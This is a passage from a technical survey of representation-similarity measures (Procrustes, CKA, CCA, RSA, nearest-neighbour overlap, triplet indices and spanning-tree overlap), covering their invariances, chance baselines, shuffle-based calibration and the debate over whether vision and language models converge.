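$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{P^2}{N}+\lVert\bar x-\bar y\rVert^2+\frac{2}{N}\left(\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*-\mathrm{tr}(X^{\top}Y)\right).$$

The second term is the error due to a shift and the third is the error due to a rotation. Neither can be negative, so the Procrustes error per item is never larger than MSE.

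The four-point example shows the difference, with a fifth prediction (e) that reverses the order of the targets, placing A, B, C and D at 3.2, 2.2, 1.0 and 0:

| Prediction | MSE | Procrustes error per item | CKA | RSA (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) every point shifted by 3 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (b) distances from the mean halved | 0.365 | 0.365 | 1 | 1 |
| (c) B and C each moved by 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.987 | 0.82 |
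| (d) every point at the mean | 1.46 | 1.46 | undefined | undefined |
| (e) mirror image | 5.84 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The shift in (a) and the reflection in (e) do not affect Procrustes distance. The shrinkage in (b) does, though it does not affect CKA or RSA. For (c), CKA is high, almost equal to the fraction of variance explained (0.986), even though two of the four items have the wrong nearest neighbours.

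Procrustes distance is also a relational measure. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, prove that it equals the Bures distance from quantum information theory, which can be computed from only the two tables of inner products, without finding a rotation. Procrustes distance is zero exactly when the two sets have identical tables of Euclidean distances.

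The closed form also works when the vectors in the two sets have different lengths, where MSE is undefined. If X has 300 columns and Y has 2,048, then $X^{\top}Y$ is a 300 × 2,048 matrix, which still has singular values. The result is the same as adding 1,748 columns of zeros to X and then finding the best rotation. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, had suggested either adding zeros or reducing both sets to the same number of principal components, the directions in which the items vary most. Reduction discards some of the variance, and Khaous and Wisniewski note that the definition doesn't specify how many components to keep. CKA, like RSA, can compare vectors of different lengths without either adjustment.

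Dividing each set by its overall size makes the comparison insensitive to scale as well. The resulting similarity, $\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*/(\lVert X\rVert_F\lVert Y\rVert_F)$, is the cosine of an angle called the Riemannian shape distance. Like P, this angle satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from X to Z is never more than the distance from X to Y plus the distance from Y to Z. Williams and colleagues point out that the usual dissimilarities based on CKA, RSA and CCA lack this property, which many clustering methods rely on. For example, suppose three sets of one-dimensional vectors have correlations of 0.87 between the first and second, 0.87 between the second and third, and 0.5 between the first and third. The values of 1 − CKA are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, which violate the inequality because 0.75 is more than 0.25 + 0.25. The shape distances are 30, 30 and 60 degrees, which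 satisfy it.

### Invariances, and why CCA has too many

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds one direction in each set such that the items' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats the search for further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and a common score is the average of the correlations. The table shows what happens to each score after a change to only one of the sets:

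| Measure | Shift | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | changes | changes | changes | changes |
| Procrustes distance | same | same | changes | changes |
| Shape distance | same | same | same | changes |
| Linear CKA | same | same | same | changes |
| RSA with Euclidean distances | same | same | same | changes |
| CCA | same | same | same | same |

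An invertible linear map can stretch some directions and squash others, as long as it doesn't flatten any completely. A reasonable argument for a similarity measure to ignore such maps is that changing the next layer's weights can undo one, leaving the network's output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues give two reasons against ignoring them.

First, the invariance makes the score meaningless when the vectors have at least as many coordinates as there are items. If the items' vectors are linearly independent, an invertible linear map can carry them to any other linearly independent arrangement, so a measure unaffected by such maps gives every one of these arrangements the same score. With 300 images and vectors of 2,048 numbers, CCA would normally give any two sets a perfect score. Second, the invariance removes information about how much variance lies in each direction. Two networks that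 agree only in their highest-variance directions get the same score as two that agree only in their lowest-variance directions, although training is sensitive to these variances.

They tested the measures on ten standard convolutional image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be the one in the same position. Linear CKA identified it 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the two versions of CCA 1.4% and 10.6%. SVCCA, which discards small directions before applying CCA, reached at most 15.1%. On Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, however, all the measures did reasonably well.

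Williams and colleagues describe a transformation that equalises the variances by an adjustable amount before the rotation. At one end of the range the result is the shape distance, and at the other it is an angle based on CCA.

### Large directions and outlying points

Kornblith and colleagues rewrote CKA in terms of principal components, which shows where its score comes from:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot w_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

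Here $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the variance of X along its i-th component, and $u_i$ lists the items' positions along that component, scaled to length 1; $\mu_j$ and $w_j$ are defined the same way for Y. The corresponding formula for CCA weights every component equally. In CKA, a shared component with ten times the variance of another in both sets counts a hundred times as much.

Suppose two sets share one component with variance 10, and each also has ten components with variance 1 that are unrelated to the other set. Half of the variance in each set is then unrelated to the other, but CKA is 100/(100 + 10) = 0.91. The normalised Procrustes similarity is 10/20 = 0.5. The scores differ because CKA sums the squares of the singular values of $X^{\top}Y$, while Procrustes sums the singular values themselves. Harvey and colleagues found that the two scores can differ by a factor of two or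 three.

*Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compares CKA with RSA across brain regions. The two scores correlated at 0.91, but CKA was relatively high in the lateral occipitotemporal cortex and low in early visual areas. The paper attributes this difference to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components.

A single item can dominate in the same way. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, analysed what happens to the CKA between a set and its own copy when part of the copy moves away in one direction. As the distance grows, CKA approaches

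$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\bar x_S\rVert^2}{\frac1N\sum_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D},\qquad D=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where ρ is the share of items that stay in place, $\bar x_S$ is their mean and D is the effective number of dimensions. Because CKA ignores shifts of the whole set, moving one item away from the rest is equivalent to moving the rest away from it, so for a single outlier ρ is 1/N. With 10,000 items, 100 effective dimensions and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the mean, the limit is about 0.001, although 9,999 items have not moved.

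Procrustes does not solve this, since the normalised similarity falls to about 0.01 in the same case. Spearman RSA is much more robust because the outlier affects only 0.02% of the distances. However far the outlier moves, those distances can only rise to the top of the ranking, so the score stays above 0.999.

### Moving CKA while the network's behaviour stays the same

Davari and colleagues first tested their formula on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions, with centres 1.1 apart, then moved all the points in one cube farther away together. CKA fell below 0.2. They describe the move as preserving local geometry. It does so within each cube, but it changes many points' nearest neighbours in the combined set. In 1,000 dimensions, two random points are about 12.9 apart on average if they are in the same cube and about 13.0 if they are in different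 cubes, so many points start with neighbours in the other cube and lose them when the cubes separate.

They then used a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They took its activations for 10,000 images and moved the activations of one class at a time in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and moved activations dropped towards 0, even though a single linear classifier labelled both sets with over 90% accuracy.

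In the last set of experiments, they retrained the network to produce chosen CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs close to the original ones:

| Target for linear CKA between layers | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
| Maximum between the first and last layers | 85.4% |
| Maximum between all layers | 85.5% |
| Minimum between all layers | 85.4% |

They could even make the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree or a goblin, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. The network trained for maximum similarity between all layers had displaced a group of images from a single class, much as in their theory, although the training objective did not specify how to change the scores.

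These experiments show that a low CKA doesn't imply different behaviour and that a high CKA between two layers need not reflect how a network normally works. They don't show that such distortions are common, because the researchers deliberately searched for them. Davari and colleagues say some of the problematic changes may not occur in many applications. They worry most about models whose training history is unknown, and they recommend using several measures, including Procrustes.

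### Debiased and deconfounded versions

CKA is biased upward when computed from a limited number of items. The diagonal of each table of pairwise similarities holds the squared lengths of the vectors, which are positive however the items are paired, so even unrelated sets get a positive score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this inflation grows with the width of the vectors relative to the number of items. Debiased CKA sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts the centring to match. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses it to estimate CKA from small batches of data, and *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) reports it alongside RSA. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*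 that the usual corrections account for sampling only some inputs, but not for recording only some neurons.

The second fault is that two networks can look alike because they received the same inputs. Similar pictures tend to produce similar activations in early layers, whatever the weights are. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), Cui, Kumar and colleagues correct for this by computing a table of similarities between the raw inputs and subtracting the best-fitting multiple of it from each network's table before comparing them. In a demonstration on the first layer with 20 images, two networks with randomised weights had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a copy trained further on similar images. After the correction, the related networks scored higher, at 0.72 against 0.43 for the random pair. The same correction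 works for RSA. In a larger test, it raised the share of trained pairs that scored clearly above random pairs from 24% to 50% for CKA and from 2% to 25% for RSA, averaged over the blocks of the network.

Neither correction removes the effect that Davari and colleagues studied, because a displaced class is a real difference between the two sets of vectors rather than a result of sampling or the inputs. Whether it should lower the score depends on whether the comparison is meant to measure the geometry or how the network uses it.

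## Counting shared nearest neighbours

Retrieval and labelling depend on which items lie nearest to a vector, but RSA and centred kernel alignment (CKA) give those close pairs little weight. Neighbour overlap uses only the nearest neighbours. For each item, it lists the k nearest neighbours in each set of vectors and computes the fraction that appear on both lists. The score is the average of this fraction over all items.

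Collell and Moens illustrate this with a cat. If its three nearest neighbours are dog, tiger and lion in one set and mouse, tiger and lion in the other, two of the three match and the cat scores 2/3. Write $\mathcal N_k^X(i)$ for the k nearest neighbours of item i within X, not counting i itself. The overlap of two sets is then

$$\mathrm{overlap}_k(X,Y)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|\mathcal N_k^X(i)\cap\mathcal N_k^Y(i)|}{k},$$

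where the bars stand for the number of items that the two lists share.

### From two sets of vectors to a count

A program usually begins by scaling every vector to length 1. For each item i, it ranks the other items in each set by their similarity to i and keeps the top k. It then counts the items that appear on both lists, divides by k and averages over all N items. As with RSA, the vectors in the two sets can have different numbers of coordinates.

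Collell and Moens called the score mean nearest neighbour overlap (mNNO). *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) used the same formula, under the name mutual k-nearest neighbours (mutual kNN), to compare image models with language models. "Mutual" means that an item is on i's list in both sets, but i need not be on that item's list. Both papers set k to 10 for their main results.

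The two versions differ only in how they prepare the vectors. Collell and Moens rank by cosine similarity, which is the inner product of the vectors after scaling them to length 1. Huh and colleagues scale the vectors in the same way but also truncate the largest coordinates, because some networks have a few extreme coordinates. The order of these steps varies. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) scales first, while *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) truncates first. Truncating after scaling shortens some vectors more than others, so the inner product is no longer exactly the cosine.

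In the four-point example, the targets A, B, C and D lie at 0, 1, 2.2 and 3.2. With Euclidean distance, the predictions score as follows:

| Prediction | Overlap at k = 1 | Overlap at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) every point shifted by 3 | 1 | 1 |
| (b) distances from the mean halved | 1 | 1 |
| (c) B and C each moved by 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (d) every point at the mean | arbitrary | arbitrary |
| (e) mirror image | 1 | 1 |

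At k = 1, (c) scores 0.5, because A and D keep their nearest neighbours and B and C do not. At k = 2 it scores 1. B's two nearest neighbours, for example, are A and C in both the targets and the predictions, and the count ignores their change in order. At k = 3 every prediction scores 1, because each list contains all the other items. In (d) all items are equally near, so the score depends on how the program breaks ties. If it picks the item with the earliest letter, (d) scores 0.5 at k = 1, the same as (c).

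### Order, rank and distance

Overlap discards the distances, the order within each list and everything beyond rank k. The map that shuffled 100 items within ten groups of ten, which RSA scored at about 0.999, has an overlap of only 0.11 at k = 1. Its overlap rises to 1 at k = 9, where each list contains the rest of the item's group. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, describe a large-scale change that overlap misses. They take three tight, well-separated groups and move the third from near the first to near the second. As long as k is smaller than the groups, each item keeps the same k nearest neighbours, so overlap stays at 1.

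Several variants keep some of the information that overlap discards. Jaccard similarity, which Klabunde and colleagues include in their survey, changes only the denominator, dividing by the number of distinct items on the two lists instead of by k. The cat then scores 2/4 instead of 2/3. Huh and colleagues describe mutual kNN as intersection over union in their summary of measures, which would be Jaccard similarity, but their formula divides by k. The choice of denominator can affect a comparison of two maps. If half the items keep all their neighbours and the rest keep none, both scores are 0.5. If every item keeps half its neighbours, overlap is still 0.5 but Jaccard is 0.33.

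The survey by Klabunde and colleagues also includes rank similarity, which compares the positions of the shared neighbours and gives more weight to the nearest. Huh and colleagues list two other variants that take account of order. The first counts the edits needed to turn one neighbour list into the other. The second finds the longest sequence of items that appears in the same order in both lists. The lists (a, b, c) and (c, a, b) have an overlap of 1, but their longest common sequence is (a, b), which scores 2/3.

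Cycle kNN finds item i's nearest neighbour in one set, then checks whether i is that neighbour's nearest neighbour in the other set. Two identical sets can score below 1. If both have points at 0, 1 and 1.5, the nearest neighbour of 0 is 1, but the nearest neighbour of 1 is 1.5, so only two of the three points pass and the score is 2/3.

Centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA) takes into account the sizes of the similarities, which a count of shared neighbours ignores. Huh and colleagues derive it from CKA by keeping only the pairs (i, j) in which j is among i's k nearest neighbours in both sets. When k is large enough to include every pair, CKNNA equals CKA. If each remaining pair counts as 1, whatever its inner products, the sum is N × k × overlap, where N is the number of vectors and overlap is the average fraction of the k neighbours that the two sets share. Huh and colleagues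 preferred these local measures partly because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

Trustworthiness and continuity come from dimension reduction, which represents long vectors with a few coordinates, often so that people can plot them. *Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction* (2024) credits both to Kaski and colleagues. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours, the items on a prediction's list that are not on the target's list:

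$$\mathrm{Trustworthiness}=1-\frac{2}{Nk(2N-3k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{j\,\text{false for}\,i}\big(r(i,j)-k\big),$$

where r(i, j) is j's rank among i's neighbours in the targets. A false neighbour that just missed the target's list costs 1, and one from far away costs much more. Continuity applies the same penalty to missing neighbours, using their ranks among the predictions. In (c) at k = 1, B and C each have one false neighbour whose true rank is 2. The total penalty is 2, the factor in front is 1/8, and trustworthiness is 0.75. Continuity is also 0.75. Overlap gives 0.5 because it treats a near miss as a complete miss.

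### Whether the measure was new in 2018

Collell and Moens define the neighbourhood structure of a set of vectors as all its pairwise similarities. RSA had compared those since 2008, so even by this definition mNNO was not the first measure of similarity between the neighbourhood structures of two sets, though they describe it as the first to the best of their knowledge.

Dimension reduction had an even closer precedent. Lee and Verleysen's co-ranking matrix counts how often a neighbour of rank r in one set has rank s in the other. For the targets (rows) and prediction (c) (columns), it is

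$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2&0\\2&2&0\\0&0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top-left entry is 2 because two items keep their nearest neighbour, and dividing by the four items gives an overlap of 0.5 at k = 1. The top-left 2 × 2 block sums to 8, and dividing by 2 × 4 gives an overlap of 1 at k = 2. In general, the overlap for N items is the sum of the top-left k × k block divided by kN. *How to Evaluate Dimensionality Reduction?* (Lueks, Mokbel and colleagues, 2011) describes existing measures as weighted sums over blocks of this matrix. It also proposes replacing k with two parameters, one to select the ranks that matter and one to set how large a change in rank to tolerate, because k does both.

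*Spectral Overlap and a Comparison of Parameter-Free, Dimensionality Reduction Quality Metrics* (2019) relates the matrix to measures including the local continuity meta-criterion, which is neighbour overlap minus its chance value. In *Graph-Theoretic Measures of Multivariate Association and Prediction*, Friedman and Rafsky (1983) measured association between vectors with graphs built from the distances between points. Nearest-neighbour lists form one such graph. The 2018 paper's contribution was a new application, comparing a learned map's predictions with its inputs as well as its targets.

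### Comparing triplets and quadruplets

The triplet similarity index (TSI) of Soares and colleagues doesn't require choosing k. It takes an anchor item and two others, and checks whether the same one of the two is closer to the anchor in both sets. The score is the share of all triplets on which the sets agree. Unrelated sets without ties score 0.5 on average.

In prediction (c), each of the four anchors has three pairs of other items to compare. One comparison is wrong for B and one for C, so TSI is 10/12 = 0.83. Prediction (d) scores 0 because a comparison that is tied in one set but not in the other counts as a disagreement.

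Without ties, TSI is 1 exactly when overlap is 1 at every k from 1 to N − 2. For imperfect matches, Soares and colleagues prove an upper bound:

$$\mathrm{TSI}\le\frac{1}{\binom{N-1}{2}}\sum_{k=1}^{N-2}k\cdot\mathrm{overlap}_k.$$

For (c) the bound is (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1)/3 = 0.83, which equals the score. The weights grow with k, so the nearest neighbours have little effect on the score in a large set. With 100 items, the ten smallest values of k together have 1.1% of the weight. TSI therefore cannot replace overlap at small k, although Soares and colleagues present it as a measure of neighbourhood agreement at all scales.

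The quadruplet similarity index (QSI) compares the distance between two items with the distance between two others. Soares and colleagues illustrate how it differs from TSI with points at 0, 1, D and D + 2, where D is large. Moving the last point to D + 1 doesn't change the order of distances from any anchor, so TSI is 1. But the gaps within the two pairs, which were 1 and 2, are now both 1. The move changes two of the three possible comparisons, so QSI drops to 1/3.

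Together the two indices reproduce a version of RSA. If RSA uses Kendall's rank correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and adjusted to count matching ties as agreement, then

$$\mathrm{RSA}_{\text{Kendall}}=\frac{4}{N+1}\,\mathrm{TSI}+\frac{N-3}{N+1}\,\mathrm{QSI}.$$

With 300 items, QSI has 98.7% of the weight. RSA is thus almost entirely a comparison of distances that have no item in common.

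### Spanning trees and agreement in distance

You and colleagues wanted a measure that, like neighbour overlap, compares only which items are related, but that covers the whole set. They use the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every item. To build it, a program starts with all items separate and goes through the pairs from the closest to the farthest. It keeps a pair only if the link joins two parts that are not yet connected. The result has N − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that both trees contain:

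$$\mathrm{tree\ overlap}(X,Y)=\frac{|T_X\cap T_Y|}{N-1}.$$

They call this H₀ skeleton overlap, after a construction in topology that yields the same links. It differs from neighbour overlap when a set has separate groups. With points at 0, 1, 2 and 8, 9, 10, the two nearest neighbours of each point are in its own group, so no neighbour list connects the groups, but the tree must include the link from 2 to 8. Prediction (c) has the same tree as the targets, A–B–C–D, and scores 1.

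You and colleagues call the measure global, but most links in a tree are short. The two earlier examples, with ten items in every group, show how much this matters:

| Measure | Items shuffled within ten groups | One of three groups moved |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap at k = 1 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Overlap at k = 9 | 1 | 1 |
| TSI | 0.95 | at most 0.75 |
| Tree overlap | 0.18 | 0.97 |

In the shuffled case, 90 of the tree's 99 links lie within groups, and a random shuffle preserves only about a fifth of them. The nine links between groups almost never match either, because both trees would have to join the same two items. When a whole group moves, only one of 29 links changes. Tree overlap therefore changes a lot with local disorder and very little with a large rearrangement, which is the opposite of what the term "global" suggests. This sensitivity to local disorder may explain why tree overlap had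 a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap across 204 pairs of vision and language models.

Neither kind of overlap checks distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that this leaves a gap in tests of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models are converging on one shared representation. In the idealised form of the hypothesis, the distances would have to agree as well. You and colleagues add that requirement gradually. They divide each set's distances by their 90th percentile and give every shared neighbour or link a weight between 0 and 1:

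$$w_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde d_X(i,j)-\log \tilde d_Y(i,j)|}{\tau}\right).$$

The weights replace the simple count in the numerator. If one rescaled distance is r times the other, with r at least 1, the weight is $r^{-1/\tau}$. A very large τ gives nearly the same result as plain overlap. A 10% difference gives a weight of 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 at τ = 0.01. Low scores are therefore expected at small τ, so You and colleagues look instead at whether larger models still score higher than smaller ones.

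### Similarity measures, ties, duplicates and hubs

Collell and Moens found similar results with cosine and Euclidean neighbours, but the two kinds of neighbour can differ when the vectors vary in length. Adding the same vector to every prediction changes the cosines between predictions but not the distances, so a constant error in a map's predictions can change the overlap of cosine neighbours but not of Euclidean neighbours.

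Ties make the neighbour lists ambiguous, and Gröger and colleagues assume there are none when they derive the chance level. A fixed rule for breaking ties makes the score reproducible, but it can create agreement. If all the vectors within each set are identical and the program always picks the earliest items, both sets produce the same lists and the overlap is 1.

Near-duplicates also raise the score. If every photograph in a gallery has an almost identical copy with an almost identical caption, nearly any two models will rank the copy first. Overlap is then close to 1 at k = 1 and at least about 0.1 at k = 10, even if the models share no other neighbours. Koepke and colleagues removed near-duplicates from their larger galleries for this reason.

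A hub is an item that appears on unusually many neighbour lists, often because it lies near the centre of the data (*Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, 2025). On average, an item appears on exactly k lists. *GICDM* (2026) describes two ways to measure departures from this average: how much more often the top 1% of items appear, and what share of items appear on no list. A hub in both sets gives almost every other item a shared neighbour. If an item is a hub in only one set, it takes a place on almost every list there, which limits overlap at k = 10 to about 0.9.

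Ranking neighbours by raw inner products can turn outliers into hubs, because a very long vector has a large inner product with every vector that points even slightly in its direction. Soares and colleagues moved 20 of 1,000 random points far away in random directions. About half of such outliers will have a positive inner product with a given point, enough to fill most of its list of ten nearest neighbours. The overlap between neighbour lists in the original and altered sets fell almost to 0, although 98% of the points had not moved. When Euclidean distance was used to find neighbours, the overlap stayed near 1. Scaling the vectors to length 1 first, as Huh and colleagues do, also prevents an outlier from becoming a hub through length alone.

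## How chance, dimension and sample density change a score

Huh and colleagues found a neighbour overlap of at most 0.16 between image models and language models, where 1 is a perfect match. They left open whether this meant poor agreement or strong agreement with some noise. The answer depends partly on what unrelated models would score, which is not zero on most measures. This baseline varies with the number of items, the width of the vectors and the number of layers the researcher tries.

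### What unrelated sets score

The chance baseline for neighbour overlap follows from counting. Suppose item j is one of item i's k nearest neighbours in X, and someone then pairs the items of X and Y at random. The list for i in Y has k places, and each of the N − 1 other items is equally likely to fill one, so j is on it with probability k/(N − 1). Adding this up over i's k neighbours gives k²/(N − 1) shared neighbours on average. Dividing by k gives the baseline:

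$$E[\mathrm{overlap}_k]=\frac{k}{N-1}.$$

Gröger and colleagues prove this for independent random vectors. The counting argument also applies to any two fixed sets whose vectors are paired at random, including sets with hubs.

In the four-point example, prediction (c) has an overlap of 0.5 at k = 1, not far above the chance level of 0.33. With ten neighbours among 1,024 items, the chance level is 0.0098, so a score of 0.16 is 16 times chance. A score that high is very unlikely to arise by chance. The number of neighbours that one item shares by chance has a standard deviation of 0.31, or 0.031 as an overlap score. If the items behave roughly independently, the average score over all 1,024 has a standard deviation of only about 0.001.

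RSA has a chance level of about zero, because a correlation subtracts the average from each list of distances. The chance level of the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is negative. If a perfect set of predictions is shuffled, the expected squared error is twice the variance of the targets, so FVE is −1.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) has a positive baseline that grows with the width d of the vectors. Suppose that all coordinates in both sets are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The true covariance between any coordinate of X and any coordinate of Y is then zero, but an estimate from N items has an expected square of 1/(N − 1). The numerator of CKA adds up these squares for every pair of coordinates. With d coordinates in each set there are d² pairs, so the errors sum to d²/(N − 1). For normally distributed coordinates, the denominator is about d(N + d)/(N − 1), which gives

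$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{d}{N+d}.$$

This is close to d/N when the vectors have few dimensions relative to the number of items, and it reaches 0.5 when d equals N. The coordinates of real activations are correlated, so the effective number of dimensions replaces d.

Gröger and colleagues give the baseline for Procrustes as of order d/N too. The exact rate depends on how one turns the distance into a score. The normalised Procrustes similarity adds up singular values where CKA adds up their squares, so for small d/N its chance level is about 0.85√(d/N), which is higher. These are the approximate baselines for vectors with 100 independent dimensions:

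| Measure | 1,024 items | 10,240 items |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.0098 | 0.0010 |
| RSA | 0 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Normalised Procrustes similarity | 0.26 | 0.08 |

Width also inflates CKA when the two sets are related. Gröger and colleagues analyse two sets that share part of their signal and would have a CKA of, for example, 0.25 with unlimited items. If the number of items stays fixed and the width grows, the measured CKA approaches 1. Random vectors in very many dimensions have nearly equal lengths and are nearly at right angles to one another, so both tables of inner products become nearly the same, with large values on the diagonal and very small ones elsewhere.

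### Taking the best of many layer pairs

Researchers rarely know which layer of one network should match which layer of another, so many compare every pair and report the highest score. This search can find a match that comparing only the final layers would miss. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) measured the neighbour overlap between all layers of an image model, DINOv3, and a language model, Qwen3-8B. The highest score, 0.143, was between layer 21 of DINOv3 and layer 30 of Qwen3-8B. Final layers never gave the highest score and were sometimes far below it.

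But the maximum of many noisy scores is higher than their average, even when no pair of layers is related. Let M be the number of layer pairs, and suppose each chance score exceeds its mean μ by t or more with a probability of at most exp(−t²/2σ²), where σ sets the width of the spread. The probability that at least one of them does so is at most M times as large. From this, Gröger and colleagues derive the bound

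$$E[\text{maximum}]\le\mu+3\sigma\sqrt{\ln M}.$$

The bound holds even if the scores depend on one another. A 12-layer and a 32-layer model have 384 layer pairs, and the highest of 384 independent, normally distributed scores is on average about three standard deviations above the mean. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other. For neighbour overlap at k = 10 among 1,024 items, three standard deviations is only about 0.003. Searching for the highest score affects CKA more, because it also tends to select layers whose vectors spread over more dimensions and therefore have a higher chance score.

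Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of models whose layers contained only random numbers. The highest CKA across layer pairs rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128. Correcting each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum did not remove the rise, so the correction has to account for selecting the highest score.

### Calibration by shuffling

Their solution is to run the whole analysis again on shuffled data, many times, and compare the real result with the shuffled ones:

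1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the maximum, T.
2. Shuffle the order of the items in the second model, using the same shuffle for all its layers. Recompute every score and keep the maximum.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are B shuffled maxima. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.
4. Sort the B shuffled maxima together with T, from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the value at position 0.95(B + 1), rounded up. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
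5. Count the shuffled maxima that are at least as high as T, add 1 and divide by B + 1. This is the p-value.
6. Report the calibrated score, which is (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if T is below τ.

For a single pair of layers, the procedure is the same except that it takes no maximum. A perfect match still scores 1. Calibration barely changes an overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.013, which becomes 0.149, but it reduces a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.55 to 0.11.

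The procedure works for any measure with a known maximum and requires no formula for the baseline. It takes little compute for measures that use only pairwise relations, because the program can compute the neighbour lists or inner products once and then relabel the items. It assumes that all items are interchangeable, so if the data come in groups, such as several frames from each video, the shuffle has to account for them. A calibrated score above zero shows only that the two sets are related to some degree, which is easy to achieve for two models that process pictures and descriptions of the same things.

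### The claim that vision and language models converge

These baselines became important in a dispute over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on one shared representation as they grow more capable. In the original 2024 study, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then computed neighbour overlap at k = 10 for the best pair of layers. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models. Huh and colleagues chose neighbour overlap partly because CKA had shown only a very weak trend in their first attempts.

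*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, a 2025 survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues, counted this work among growing evidence that large models represent data similarly across architectures and data types. It listed better evaluation standards as an open need.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which makes 204 pairs, and calibrated every score. For each measure they then correlated the scores with the language models' capability ranking:

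| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes row covers only 48 pairs because the measure is slow to recompute for every shuffle. The rows differ because the measures have different baselines. More capable models tend to be wider and deeper, which raises their chance CKA, so part of the apparent convergence is a rise in the baseline. The chance overlap is 10/1,023 for every model, regardless of width.

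Calibration removed much of the trend in CKA, but all 204 pairs remained more similar than chance on both kinds of measure. It is uncertain how much of the trend remains, because the calibrated correlation is 0.45 for one version of CKA and −0.01 for the other, even though debiasing and calibration should correct the same effect of width.

Gröger and colleagues also tested CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel, which responds only to pairs that lie close together. They found no agreement between models after calibration. They concluded that models are becoming more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are. They found the same contrast between CKA and overlap when they compared language models with video models, although the trend in overlap was clear only for the larger video models.

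### What happens in a denser gallery

Ten neighbours among 1,024 items are the nearest 1% of the gallery, the set of items searched for neighbours. Koepke and colleagues argue that this is a coarse measure. In a small gallery, two models can agree on the nearest item because nothing closer is available. In a larger one, the image nearest to a picture of a car may show another car in the same pose, while the nearest caption describes the same model of car in a different pose.

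They kept the 1,024 original items as queries and enlarged the gallery, first to a million items from Wikipedia and then to 15 million from the web. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap fell steeply:

| Neighbours counted | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| k = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

The overlap stayed stable as the gallery grew when k was set to 1% of the gallery size. With a million items, stronger language models still had clearly higher overlap at k = 10,000, but no longer did at k = 10.

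This fall could be a property of the measure, so Koepke and colleagues ran the same test on pairs of language models and pairs of vision models. As the gallery grew to a million items, the overlap at k = 1 stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two sizes of OpenLLaMA and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2. The overlap between vision and language models still fell when they chose the best layers again for each gallery size. It also fell when they replaced the captions with descriptions of about 500 words, although the longer descriptions raised the scores.

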